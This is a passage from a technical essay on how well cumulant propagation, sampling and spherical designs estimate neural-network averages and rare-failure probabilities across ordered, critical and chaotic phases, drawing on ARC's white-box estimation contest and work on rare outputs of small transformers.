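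For averages, the same idea would mean that if a random-looking network's average is much larger than is likely by chance, something in its weights explains why. A mechanistic estimator could then start with an estimate of zero and correct it when given the explanation.

### How an average forgets the early layers

Most chaotic networks, including the erf example, have averages far from zero, so the argument for them relies on the error gain instead. In the chaotic erf network, nearby inputs move apart, but an error in one layer's means keeps shrinking through later layers while the spread stays at 0.46. Relative to the spread, the squared error halves in about 7 layers and falls by 99 percent in about 48, whereas in an ordered network it hardly shrinks.

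Similarly, a small disturbance soon makes a weather forecast useless, but the climate, meaning the statistics of the weather, remains predictable. *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate* (2017) defines climate as an average over parallel runs of the same system, with the same external forcing but different starting conditions. A network's average over inputs has the same form. The weights, which are the same in every run, correspond to the forcing, and the inputs correspond to the starting conditions.

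The forgetting is strong enough that one can ignore most of a very deep chaotic network. Suppose someone discards everything except the last $k$ layers and feeds Gaussian noise of the right size into them. In the limit of large width, the average of this shortened network differs from the true average by an expected squared amount of $c^*-C_k(0)$, where $C_k(0)$ is the result of applying the correlation map $k$ times to 0. For the chaotic erf network this gives:

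| Last layers kept | Squared error divided by spread | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 170 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 19,000 |

These figures assume one can compute the shortened network's average exactly. Each tenfold reduction in squared error takes about 24 more layers, whether the full network has 200 layers or 200,000. For a fixed accuracy, estimating the average of a chaotic network of any depth therefore reduces to a fixed-depth problem, the kind Wu and colleagues' theorems address.

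A sampler can save the same work by running its inputs through only the last $k$ layers. As in the ordered phase, the advantage therefore grows with depth only in comparison with plain Monte Carlo.

### What mathematicians have proved about memory loss

In *Memory loss for time-dependent dynamical systems*, Ott, Stenlund and Young (2012) studied systems that apply a different function at each step, as a network does at each layer. They distinguish two ways such a system can forget where it started. Trajectories can merge, as they do in an ordered network, or they can separate so quickly that any two starting distributions soon become indistinguishable, even though individual points never meet.

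The doubling map illustrates how chaos can cause forgetting. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so each step doubles the distance between two nearby points. Now start with a distribution whose density is $1+b(x-\tfrac12)$, which favors one end of the interval. The density at a point $x$ after one step is the average of the old density at the two points that land there, $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$. This works out to

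$$1+\frac b2\Big(x-\frac12\Big),$$

so the tilt halves at every step. The stretching that separates nearby points also smooths out the distribution.

Ott and colleagues prove more generally that the difference between any two smooth positive starting densities decays exponentially if every function in the sequence is smooth, has bounded curvature and stretches all small distances by at least a fixed factor above 1. Their proof matches the two distributions piece by piece. After enough stretching, both densities exceed some positive constant everywhere, so they have a part in common, and that part stays common. Repeating the argument on the unmatched remainder removes a fixed fraction of it each round.

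Stretching alone does not guarantee forgetting if the maps have jumps. A map that stretches each half of an interval over itself is chaotic within each half, but every point stays in the half where it started, so the map never erases that information. Ott and colleagues need extra conditions to rule out such cases. *Exponential loss of memory for random Lasota–Yorke convex maps* (2026) relaxes another requirement. It proves exponential forgetting for a class of randomly chosen interval maps that need to stretch only on average near one endpoint. The result covers the quenched case, in which the random sequence of maps is fixed, as a network's weights are. Forgetting can also be slower than exponential. In *Polynomial loss of memory for maps of the interval* (2014), the maps barely stretch near one point, and the proven bound on the remaining memory decays only as a power of the number of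 steps.

None of these theorems applies directly to a neural network. The results for random and piecewise maps cover functions of one variable. Ott and colleagues' theorem for smooth maps allows many dimensions, but it requires the map to stretch in every direction at every point, and an erf layer compresses any signal that reaches the flat parts of the curve. The theorems do show that chaos and rapid forgetting are compatible, and that forgetting can fail when a system has regions that don't mix.

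### Computing statistics directly

Forgetting helps an estimator only if the estimator can follow the statistics without following individual inputs. Climate scientists have tried this by solving equations whose unknowns are the statistics themselves, an approach the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1967. In *Statistics of the General Circulation from Cumulant Expansions*, Marston (2010) solved such equations for a simplified atmosphere and reproduced statistics that researchers usually get by averaging a long simulation. One advantage of this approach, according to *Dimensional Reduction of Direct Statistical Simulation* (Allawala, Tobias and Marston, 2017), is that means and covariances usually change slowly compared with the flow.

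The method is close to cumulant propagation and requires the same choice of where to truncate. *Statistics of the stochastically-forced Lorenz attractor by the Fokker-Planck equation* (2016) applies it to Lorenz's three-variable model of chaos. Cumulants up to the third order were enough to reproduce the low-order statistics. The chaotic motion also produced fine detail in the high-order statistics, but adding noise erased it. An estimator that tracks only a few orders would miss such detail.

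*Adjoint chaos via cumulant truncation* (2018) comes closest to the argument about error gain. It studies how a chaotic system's averages respond to a small change in its parameters. Differentiating through a simulation of such a system is badly conditioned, much as gradients explode in a chaotic network. Differentiating through the cumulant equations is well conditioned, although strongly nonlinear systems need cumulants beyond the mean and covariance.

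### A prediction for wide networks

If each layer passes on 91 percent of the squared error it receives and adds a fixed amount $s$, the total levels off at about $11s$. Mean propagation's error should therefore stop growing with depth in the chaotic erf network. Most of the error each layer adds comes from covariances between neurons, which mean propagation ignores. A rough calculation of their size gives a final variance-normalized error of about $4/n$ at width $n$. At width 256, this would make mean propagation as accurate as averaging about 65 samples at any depth, for about as much computation as two runs of the network.

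For higher orders of cumulants, the factor of $L^K$ in Wu and colleagues' conjectured error bound should likewise stop growing after a few tens of layers. The factorized algorithm's operation count would still grow with the square of the depth, so in a very deep network it would make sense to apply the algorithm only to the last layers.

The prediction could fail at finite width in several ways. The error gain describes only small errors. The prediction also requires higher-order cumulants to stay small through any number of layers, but the proofs cover only a fixed number. *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2026) offers some evidence that they do stay small. It studies random recurrent networks, which have more opportunity than MLPs to build up structure because they apply the same weights at every step. It argues that each additional distinct neuron in a cumulant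 reduces the cumulant's typical size by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and it tests this scaling in simulations. The derivation is heuristic because it assumes that a sum of many terms is no larger than its leading terms suggest. A narrow network might also have separate regions that never mix, like the interval map that keeps its two halves apart, and its average would then still depend on the early layers.

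There appears to be no published test of mean or cumulant propagation deep in the chaotic phase. Wu and colleagues' slightly chaotic GELU networks are too shallow to show the error leveling off, since squared error from an earlier layer would take at least 14 layers to shrink by a factor of $e$. ARC's public contest does not provide such a test either, because AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* specifies randomly initialized ReLU networks. ARC says in its own announcement that its current methods break down as depth grows, but its main experiments used ReLU networks on the critical line.

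The closest experiment, in *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023), is about how a chaotic network's average changes with the network's parameters. Small changes in this network grow by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 over 50 layers. The algorithm, which avoids backpropagation, accurately estimated the derivative of the average from 100,000 sampled runs in a minute on one processor thread. So the average's response could be estimated even though individual runs were extremely sensitive.

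This result required adding noise at every layer. A follow-up, *Ergodic and foliated kernel-differentiation method for linear responses of random systems* (2024), explains that the exact derivative carries no useful information for the network without noise. The network has only nine neurons per layer, so it is weak evidence about wide networks. But it suggests that a narrow chaotic network's average may depend on the weights too irregularly for an argument based on small errors to work.

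## Accumulating error in the critical phase

The effect of errors from early layers also fades in a critical network, but more slowly than in a chaotic one. Winer's premise is that gradients at criticality vanish "just fast enough". There is much more evidence for this phase than for the other two because every network in ARC's 2026 public contest was critical. At width 256 and depth 32, cumulant propagation performed about as well as sampling on a small computing budget and clearly worse on a large one. On wider, shallower networks, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 200.

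### How slowly old errors fade

For ReLU networks with He initialization, the error gain is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the signals of two independent inputs. A contest participant, trim_qewas (2026), in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class*, works out that each layer reduces this angle by about $\theta^2/3\pi$, so that $\theta\approx3\pi/\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The error gain is therefore about

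$$1-\frac{3}{\ell}.$$

Multiplying these factors from layer $\ell_0$ to layer $L$ gives about $(\ell_0/L)^3$. Over the same layers, the spread falls to about $(\ell_0/L)^2$ of its starting value, so an old error's variance-normalized size falls only in proportion to $\ell_0/L$. In critical networks with smooth activations, the exponents are 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, which gives the same ratio.

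These formulas hold only for very deep networks. If one iterates the correlation map exactly, an error present at layer 10 in the critical network keeps about 43 percent of its variance-normalized size at layer 32. Over the same layers, it would keep about 12 percent in the chaotic erf network and nearly all in the ordered one.

Each layer also adds new error. If the new squared error is a constant fraction $s$ of the spread, the total after $L$ layers is about $sL/2$ times the spread, and this ratio grows without limit as layers are added. To keep the ratio bounded, the new squared error at layer $\ell$ must shrink relative to the spread at least as fast as $1/\ell$. For cumulant propagation, "just fast enough" would have to mean at least this fast.

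### The contest

In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, an entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network with He initialization and no biases, and must estimate every neuron's average activation over standard Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, ranks entries by mean squared error on the last layer. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth to 32 and the budget to $2.72\times10^{11}$ FLOPs per network. One run of such a network takes about 4.2 million FLOPs, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs.

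An entry's score is its error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it uses, with fractions below 0.1 counted as 0.1. Lower is better. Halving the number of Monte Carlo samples doubles the error and halves the fraction of the budget used, so Monte Carlo's score is the same at any fraction above 0.1. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that score as $6.47\times10^{-7}$.

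### From one layer to thirty-two

Henry ran ARC's second-order cumulant propagation ($K=2$) on 40 of the 32-layer networks and measured an average error of $6.28\times10^{-5}$. Henry's sampling entry had an error of $1.61\times10^{-6}$, 39 times lower.

That comparison is unfair to cumulant propagation, because the sampling entry used far more computation. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, $K=2$ needs 1.4 percent of the budget, the equivalent of about 900 runs of the network. With 900 samples, Monte Carlo has an error of about $4.6\times10^{-5}$, so the two methods have similar errors at equal compute. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports a comparison by Henry at matched compute. The median ratio of the two errors was 1.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

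$K=2$ only ties with sampling, even though each step is accurate. When Henry supplied the true means and covariances at layer 31 and used $K=2$ only for the last layer, the error was $1.16\times10^{-6}$. If errors did not build up, $K=2$ would beat sampling by a factor of about 40 with equal compute.

At layer 8, the same one-step test gave an error of $3.8\times10^{-6}$. The spread is about 0.17 at layer 8 and 0.04 at layer 32, so the new error is about $2.3\times10^{-5}$ of the spread at layer 8 and $2.8\times10^{-5}$ at layer 32. The premise holds only if this fraction falls to about a quarter of its value, but it does not fall.

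Henry then reset one part of the estimate to its true value at every layer and let the method compute the rest:

| Reset to the true value at every layer | Error at layer 32 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| Means | $1.64\times10^{-6}$ |
| Variances | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| Full covariance matrix | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |

Only correcting the means helps. Correcting the variances or covariances, surprisingly, makes the estimate worse.

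### Why errors in the means persist

In *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier* (2026), the participant hyojun_kwon describes mean propagation at criticality as a feedback loop with a gain of 1. Each layer passes on the error it receives without reducing it, then adds more. The measured gain was slightly above 1.

According to the formula for the error gain, the squared error should instead shrink by about 7 percent per layer at layer 32, and by more in earlier layers. But the formula assumes a neuron's error is unrelated to its mean. If every activation in a layer is estimated 1 percent too high, every later activation will also be 1 percent too high, because a ReLU network without biases passes on any rescaling unchanged. An error in overall scale therefore never fades, and its variance-normalized size grows because the spread keeps shrinking. This is an exception to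 the earlier result that inherited errors cannot grow relative to the spread.

The contest networks show this kind of error. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the participant pscamillo found that multiplying every $K=2$ estimate by 0.992 reduced the mean squared error about threefold. That would reduce Henry's figure to about $2\times10^{-5}$. A rough calculation from the one-step errors, with each fading at the rate the formula predicts, gives about the same total. So about two thirds of the error seems to come from a shared scale error that does not fade, and the rest from the accumulated one-step errors. Nobody has derived the factor of 0.992 from theory.

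With that one constant, $K=2$ has about half the error of Monte Carlo for the same amount of computation. The contest score doesn't show this advantage because it counts every entry as using at least 10 percent of the compute budget.

### Errors that partly cancel

According to Henry, the covariance resets failed because errors in the covariances partly cancel errors in the means. A ReLU neuron's mean activation rises with its variance. The factor of 0.992 implies that the estimated means are too high, so variances that are too low would partly correct them. Supplying the true variances would remove that correction.

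More accurate steps can also make the whole estimate worse. Henry corrected each layer using the true third- and fourth-order cumulants of single neurons. This cut the error in the means from $2.7\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-8}$ per step, but raised the total error over 32 layers from $6.3\times10^{-5}$ to $8.8\times10^{-5}$. hyojun_kwon trained a replacement for the layer update that was 40 percent more accurate on a single step, but its error exploded when the update was applied repeatedly.

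Henry had more success fitting corrections to the estimator's own inaccurate state. The procedure fits the correction for layer 1, applies it, fits the correction for layer 2 to the result, and so on. On networks outside the training set, this reduced the error about 8.4-fold, to $7.4\times10^{-6}$. But the corrections also use cumulants measured from 4,096 runs of each network, so the method now requires sampling. After AIcrowd changed its cost model, Henry reported an official score of $1.77\times10^{-6}$, still nearly three times worse than plain Monte Carlo.

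### Higher orders help less in deep networks

In shallow networks, one can buy more accuracy by tracking higher-order cumulants. With four hidden layers, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. hyojun_kwon measured how the benefit of going from $K=2$ to $K=3$ changes with depth at width 256:

| Layers | How many times lower the error is with $K=3$ | Growth of the $K=3$ error since the previous row |
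|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | |
| 8 | 55 | 3.1-fold |
| 16 | 8 | 7.9-fold |
| 32 | 1.3 | 11.8-fold |

Wu and colleagues' conjectured error bound implies that the variance-normalized error with $K=3$ should grow about eightfold when the depth doubles. Over the last doubling, the error grew by more than that, even before adjusting for the shrinking spread. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory at 16 layers, where it needed 61.5 gigabytes.

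Participants disagree about the figure at 32 layers. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) gives an error of $6.8\times10^{-5}$ for a version of cumulant propagation that uses little compute and $7.2\times10^{-6}$ for one that uses 3.04 times the whole budget. That is a ninefold improvement rather than 1.3-fold. Monte Carlo with as much compute as the larger version would have an error of about $2\times10^{-7}$, so cumulant propagation is much less accurate on either measurement.

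The best sampling-free entry in the census was Team Puffi's. It tracks third-order cumulants and reconstructs the fourth-order ones at each layer from a few patterns in the covariances, using a small set of fitted coefficients. It had about half the error of full fourth-order propagation and used a tiny fraction of the compute. Its score was $1.65\times10^{-6}$, about 2.6 times worse than Monte Carlo.

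### What scored best

The best documented entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, mainly using spherical designs. A spherical design is a finite set of directions on which every polynomial up to some degree has exactly the same average as it has over all directions. Directions are enough because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the output, so the average over Gaussian inputs equals the average over all directions times a known constant.

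skibidi toilet used 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular vectors together with their opposites. Any two vectors from different sets have an inner product of $\pm1/16$, which spreads the directions very evenly. The design is exact for polynomials up to degree 5. These account for only about 36 percent of the output's variance, and extending the design to degree 6 would take about 2.9 million directions.

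On 100 new networks, this entry had an error of $2.6\times10^{-7}$ and a score of $1.07\times10^{-7}$, six times better than Monte Carlo. It ran about as many inputs as plain sampling can run on the full budget, and its error was 2.5 times lower. The rest of the improvement came from using less compute per input. The entry computed the first layer with a fast transform, multiplied matrices with fewer operations, and dropped neurons that almost never switched on in a pilot of 1,344 inputs.

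Choosing better directions would hardly reduce the error. The census describes a proof by another participant, kaileh57, that in the limit of infinite width, no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can improve on this design by more than 0.023 percent, by the proof's measure of error. Further gains have to come from runs that use less compute or from examining the particular network.

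Some entries did examine the network. Team SOX used a low-compute analytic pass to find neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off, treated them as linear or zero, respectively, and used its samples for the rest. Its score was $1.55\times10^{-7}$. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) sampled the first 31 layers and computed the last one analytically. Its score in the census was $4.98\times10^{-7}$.

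hyojun_kwon used cumulant propagation to supply a control variate, meaning a related quantity whose true average one already knows. Suppose the sampled inputs happen to give a middle layer activations above their true average. Those same inputs probably push the final layer off too, so one can estimate the effect and subtract it. Analytic propagation supplies the middle layer's true average.

The layer used as the control has to be deep enough to predict the output but shallow enough for the analytic average to be accurate. A control at layer 1 reduced the variance only about 1.2-fold. One just before the last layer would reduce it about 110-fold if its average were known exactly, but by that depth the analytic average has accumulated so much error that the correction does worse than plain sampling. Layers 5 to 8 worked best, reducing the variance 2.4-fold.

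### Do these methods count as mechanistic?

Spherical designs are partly deductive. Exact arguments eliminate the input's length and the errors on low-degree polynomials. But most of the variance lies at higher degrees, where the method relies on untested directions behaving like tested ones, an assumption not allowed in a mechanistic estimate. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) likewise counts such methods as running the network many times. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) express less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling, except for clever ones based on interesting structural observations.

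The hybrid methods are harder to classify. In the control-variate method, the analytic part makes sampling more efficient, but the samples still determine the answer. The method is good evidence that the weights contain useful information at depth 32, but not that sampling is unnecessary there.

These entries also make the matching sampling principle harder to satisfy. ARC argued that mechanistic estimators can match clever samplers too. If so, a mechanistic estimator should reach a score of about $10^{-7}$ on these networks, but Team Puffi's score is more than ten times worse.

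### The top of the leaderboard

For a while, two undocumented entries had errors in the low $10^{-9}$s, roughly a hundred times below the best published methods. hyojun_kwon wrote that entries fitted directly to the 50 public networks dominated the top ranks. The census cites an analysis that found that memorizing the public networks was not enough to explain the very lowest errors. A rescoring in August removed both entries without a public explanation. The entry in first place after the rescoring had an error of $3.63\times10^{-8}$, and its method was also undocumented.

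When marius_binner asked about overfitting in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, AIcrowd replied that it would rerun up to two entries per team on newly generated networks and award the score prizes based only on those results, not on the public ranking. Phase 1 offered \$50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 a further \$100,000. The Phase 1 reruns were still in progress when Phase 2 opened. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and according to a participant's post, the winners were to be announced on 15 November.

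### Wider and shallower networks

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a change to networks with width 1,024 and 16 layers. Variations on sampling had done best in Phase 1, and the organizers wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. The new networks are just as critical as the old ones, but their ratio of depth to width is 1/64 instead of 1/8.

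The results reversed when 504aldo published a sampling-free estimator in *Everything we tried* (2026). The estimator tracks third-order cumulants and infers the fourth-order ones from the covariances. It used a quarter of the budget and had an error of $2.13\times10^{-8}$, for a score of $5.4\times10^{-9}$. Plain sampling scored about $1.2\times10^{-6}$, more than 200 times worse. Some of the estimator's constants are fitted, including one per layer, which 504aldo estimated on eight public networks.

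Basic $K=2$ propagation also improved. At equal cost it had about 13 times less error than sampling, compared with rough parity in Phase 1. Wu and colleagues' conjecture predicts a change of about this size. $K=2$ costs about as much as $n$ runs, apart from constants, so its error relative to sampling should be proportional to

$$\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^2\times n=\frac{L^2}{n}.$$

This fell from 4 in Phase 1 to 1/4 in Phase 2, a sixteenfold drop.

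Early layers still mattered in these networks. When 504aldo tracked only the third-order cumulants that arose in the four most recent layers, the error rose to about $10^{-6}$. The same cut should add less error in a deep enough chaotic network.

Phase 2 shows that criticality alone does not defeat mechanistic estimation. ARC still treats estimation for networks that are deep relative to their width as an open problem. When it announced the contest, ARC was "very confident" that its methods could be significantly improved, and it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. The Phase 1 entries published so far do not support that expectation.

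### Depth or criticality?

Every network in the contest was critical, so the contest cannot show whether cumulant propagation failed at depth 32 because of the phase or the depth. The error might have built up just as badly in ordered or chaotic networks.

In a partial test, trim_qewas added the same positive bias to every neuron in a 32-layer ReLU network. A bias of 0.15 cut the relative error to about a sixth, and larger biases reduced it further. But the bias also makes the outputs for different inputs more alike, which helps sampling too. Without the spread of each network's outputs, we can't tell whether the estimator improved relative to sampling.

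A control would compare ordered, critical and chaotic networks of the same size, such as width 256 and depth 32, at equal compute and with errors divided by the spread. The networks would need an activation like erf or tanh, because ReLU doesn't allow all three phases. If the error keeps growing with depth only in the critical network, the phase matters, but if it grows at a similar rate in all three, depth is the cause.

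The critical erf network would be informative even without the other two. Its signal quickly returns to a fixed size, so the scale error that seems to cause most of the trouble in the contest should fade. If $K=2$ clearly beat sampling on that network at depth 32, much of the Phase 1 error of $K=2$ would come from a special property of ReLU networks without biases rather than from criticality.

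## Rare-failure probabilities in each phase

A failure probability is also the average over inputs of a function that equals 1 when the network fails and 0 when it doesn't. But we can learn little about this probability from an accurate estimate of the average output. Suppose the output follows a standard Gaussian and the network fails when the output exceeds 5, which happens on about 3 inputs in 10 million. If we change the network so that the output jumps to 6 on one input in 100,000, the average output rises by only 0.00006, but the failure probability becomes about 36 times as large.

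Estimating a small failure probability $p$ by counting failures is slow. After $1/p$ runs, there is still a 37 percent chance of having seen no failures, and getting within 10 percent of $p$ takes about $100/p$ runs.

### Small errors matter in ordered networks

In the ordered erf network with 32 hidden layers, an output has a standard deviation of $s=0.0016$ over random inputs, around an average that is typically about 1 in size. If the network is much wider than it is deep, the output is nearly Gaussian. Suppose the network fails when the output exceeds a threshold $T$. With $m$ for the average output, the failure probability is roughly

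$$p\approx 1-\Phi\Big(\frac{T-m}{s}\Big).$$

The probability $p$ depends only on the distance to the threshold in units of $s$, and it is extremely sensitive to that distance. The table assumes a threshold five standard deviations above the true average.

| Error in the estimate | Estimated probability | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | |
| Average too high by $0.1s$ | $4.8\times10^{-7}$ | 1.7 times too high |
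| Average too high by $s$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 110 times too high |
| Average too low by $s$ | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | 290 times too low |
| $s$ too large by 10 percent | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ | 10 times too high |
| $s$ too small by 10 percent | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 21 times too low |
| Average too high by 0.01 | 0.89 | 3 million times too high |

The error in the last row is about one percent of the output. This would be harmless for most purposes, but here it makes a very rare failure look nearly certain.

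Estimating $p$ to within 10 percent requires knowing the average to within about $0.02s$ and $s$ to within about 0.4 percent. If the output is Gaussian, about 34,000 runs are enough to measure both, while counting failures would take about 350 million. So in this phase a sampler can avoid most of those runs by fitting a Gaussian, and a mechanistic estimator has to be faster than that sampler too.

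Most thresholds are so far from the network's average output that there is little need to estimate the probability of crossing them. A threshold 0.1 from the average is 62 standard deviations away. Whether any realistic input reaches it depends on the network's largest gradients, which the Lipschitz bound limits only loosely. With the threshold fixed at 1, only about one network in 250 has an average within five standard deviations of it. For the others, the average alone shows whether the output almost always or almost never crosses the threshold.

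### How far into the tail a Gaussian works

The Gaussian formula eventually fails in every phase, and the sizes of the higher cumulants show roughly where. For a single neuron in a wide random network with polynomial activations and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that the third and fourth cumulants are typically at most of order $1/n$, and the fifth and sixth at most of order $1/n^2$.

At a distance of $t$ standard deviations, a cumulant $\kappa_r$, measured in units of the standard deviation, changes the logarithm of the tail probability by about $\kappa_r t^r/r!$. The largest corrections are therefore of order $t^4/n$, and the next largest are of order $t^6/n^2$. Apart from constants, this gives three limits:

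- The plain Gaussian works while $t$ is well below $n^{1/4}$, which is 4 at width 256.
- A Gaussian whose exponent includes the first corrections works while $t$ is well below $n^{1/3}$, or about 6.
- Beyond $\sqrt n$, or 16, cumulants of every order matter.

Cumulant propagation adds the corrections to the probability instead of its logarithm, so it fails somewhat sooner than the second limit suggests. With $g$ for the bell curve, the corrected estimate is

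$$1-\Phi(t)+g(t)\Big[\frac{\kappa_3}{6}(t^2-1)+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}(t^3-3t)\Big].$$

The constants depend on the activation and the depth. In these units $\kappa_4$ is the excess kurtosis, which is positive when extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. For ReLU networks with He initialization, a leading-order calculation gives an average excess kurtosis of about $10/n$ after one ReLU layer, $16/n$ after two and $22/n$ after three, which is 0.086 at width 256. The third cumulant is also of order $1/n$, but its sign varies between neurons.

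A Gaussian whose variance fluctuates by about 17 percent has an excess kurtosis of 0.086. The table models the true distribution this way and ignores the third cumulant, so its figures are rough.

| Standard deviations from the average | Probability in the model | Error of the plain Gaussian | Error with the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | 17% | under 1% |
| 4 | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ | 45% | 2% |
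| 5 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 74% | 21% |
| 6 | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 92% | 57% |

At width 256, an estimator with low-order corrections should therefore be useful for probabilities down to about one in a million, and of little use below one in 100 million.

Depth affects this range differently in each phase. In the critical ReLU network, the excess kurtosis grows by about $6/n$ per layer over these first few layers. If that rate continued, the excess kurtosis would reach about 0.7 in a 32-layer network of width 256. The first correction would then be as large as the Gaussian estimate at only 2.7 standard deviations, where the probability is still a few in a thousand.

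In a chaotic network the effect of early layers fades, so the excess kurtosis should level off and the usable range should stop shrinking. However, no finite set of corrections can remove the limit on that range. In the chaotic erf network at width 256, activations lie between $-1$ and $1$, so their weighted sum can't exceed about 18 in size, which is 27 standard deviations. The true probability of exceeding that bound is zero, but the Gaussian formula gives a positive probability.

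Ordered networks should keep the range they have after the first few layers. Their later layers are almost linear, and a wide random linear layer leaves the excess kurtosis nearly unchanged on average. The outputs concentrate, but their tails don't become more Gaussian when measured in standard deviations.

### A test on shallow critical networks

Wu and colleagues tested rare events directly in ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the function's average is the probability that its input exceeds 3.

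The probability of crossing the same threshold varies widely between neurons. After three ReLU layers, a neuron's input has a standard deviation of about 0.89 over random inputs, while its average varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a neuron's average is zero, the threshold is 3.4 standard deviations away, and the neuron's input would cross it about 4 times in 10,000 if the input were Gaussian. Under the same assumption, an average of $-1.1$ lowers the probability to about two in a million.

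The team compared the factorized version of cumulant propagation with $K=3$ to Monte Carlo with $N=5{,}695$ samples, which used a similar number of FLOPs. They grouped the results by true probability. At probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$, or about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that error, roughly 1,100 times as many as it used here. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every baseline until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$, or about 2 in 100 million. At lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero. This fits the range estimated from the cumulants.

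One baseline used samples to estimate each neuron's mean and variance, then assumed a Gaussian distribution. It was about as accurate when those estimates were replaced with means and variances from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Another baseline also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It was more accurate than the Gaussian baseline but less accurate than cumulant propagation, which computes the third cumulant more accurately than 5,695 samples can estimate it.

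This is strong evidence that a mechanistic estimate can be useful for rare events, and not just better than a weak baseline. But the networks were critical and shallow, and the failure was simply one neuron crossing a threshold.

The same paper proposes training networks on such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a failure that never occurred during training. It tests the method only on small random networks, with an ordinary loss. When a network of width 8 was trained to imitate one of width 16, standard training on samples was slightly more efficient than training on estimates.

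### Samplers that search for failures

Importance sampling, which oversamples failures and reweights them, can estimate rare-event probabilities with far fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo. Suppose an output is a linear function of Gaussian inputs and the threshold is five standard deviations away. Shifting the inputs so that half the runs cross the threshold gives the probability to within 10 percent in about 570 runs, compared with 350 million for plain Monte Carlo. The gain would be smaller for the ordered erf network because it is not linear, but its outputs change smoothly enough to use gradients to choose which way to shift the inputs.

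Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It starts with a population of random inputs, discards those furthest from failing, copies the rest and changes each copy slightly. It then repeats the process on the new population with a stricter cutoff. A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten.

Splitting relies on nearby inputs having similar outputs, and so does importance sampling when it has to search for failures step by step. Both methods should work well at criticality, where small distances between inputs stay about the same on average. In a chaotic network, inputs must be much closer together to have similar outputs. After 100 layers of the chaotic erf network, small distances have grown 665-fold, so the steps must be about 665 times smaller. A random walk then needs about 440,000 times as many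 steps to travel the same distance.

Physicists have faced the same problem when searching for rare trajectories of chaotic systems. In *Importance Sampling of Rare Events in Chaotic Systems*, Leitão, Viana Parente Lopes and Altmann (2017) found that simple moves between neighboring starting points were inefficient. When they matched the size of the moves to the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, the number of samples needed for exponentially rare trajectories grew only polynomially, in systems with up to 16 dimensions. *Efficiency of Monte Carlo Sampling in Chaotic Systems* (2014) reports that the computation needed for uniform sampling grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, while for importance sampling it grows as a power of that length, with an exponent of at least 2.

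So chaos alone doesn't make these samplers fail. But the physics results may not carry over to networks, because they assume that the quantity of interest builds up over the whole trajectory, as *Taming chaos to sample rare events* (2019) states explicitly. One such quantity is the time a trajectory takes to escape from a region. A neighboring trajectory that stays close for the first half then shares half of what makes the original rare. A network's output depends only on its last layer, and in a chaotic network similarity in the early layers gradually fades, so two inputs that stay close for half the layers may have little in common at the output.

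A sampler could avoid much of this by searching among the activations of a late layer instead of among inputs. Small distances grow only 3.7-fold over the last 20 layers of the chaotic erf network. But this would require knowing how those activations are distributed, including their tails. Nobody seems to have tried either approach on a network deep in the chaotic phase, so the expected disadvantage there remains a prediction.

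### Rare outputs of small language models

For trained networks, the main evidence comes from Wu and Hilton, who studied transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton drew random input tokens from eight distributions and asked how often a target token got the highest logit. They obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) runs and allowed each estimation method 65,536 ($2^{16}$) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling has less than a 1 percent chance of producing an event with probability $10^{-7}$ even once.

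Two of the four methods tested were importance samplers. The first used gradients to choose tokens more likely to produce the target, treating each position independently, and the second moved from one input to the next through small changes. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations. Gaussian logit difference fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 observed activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

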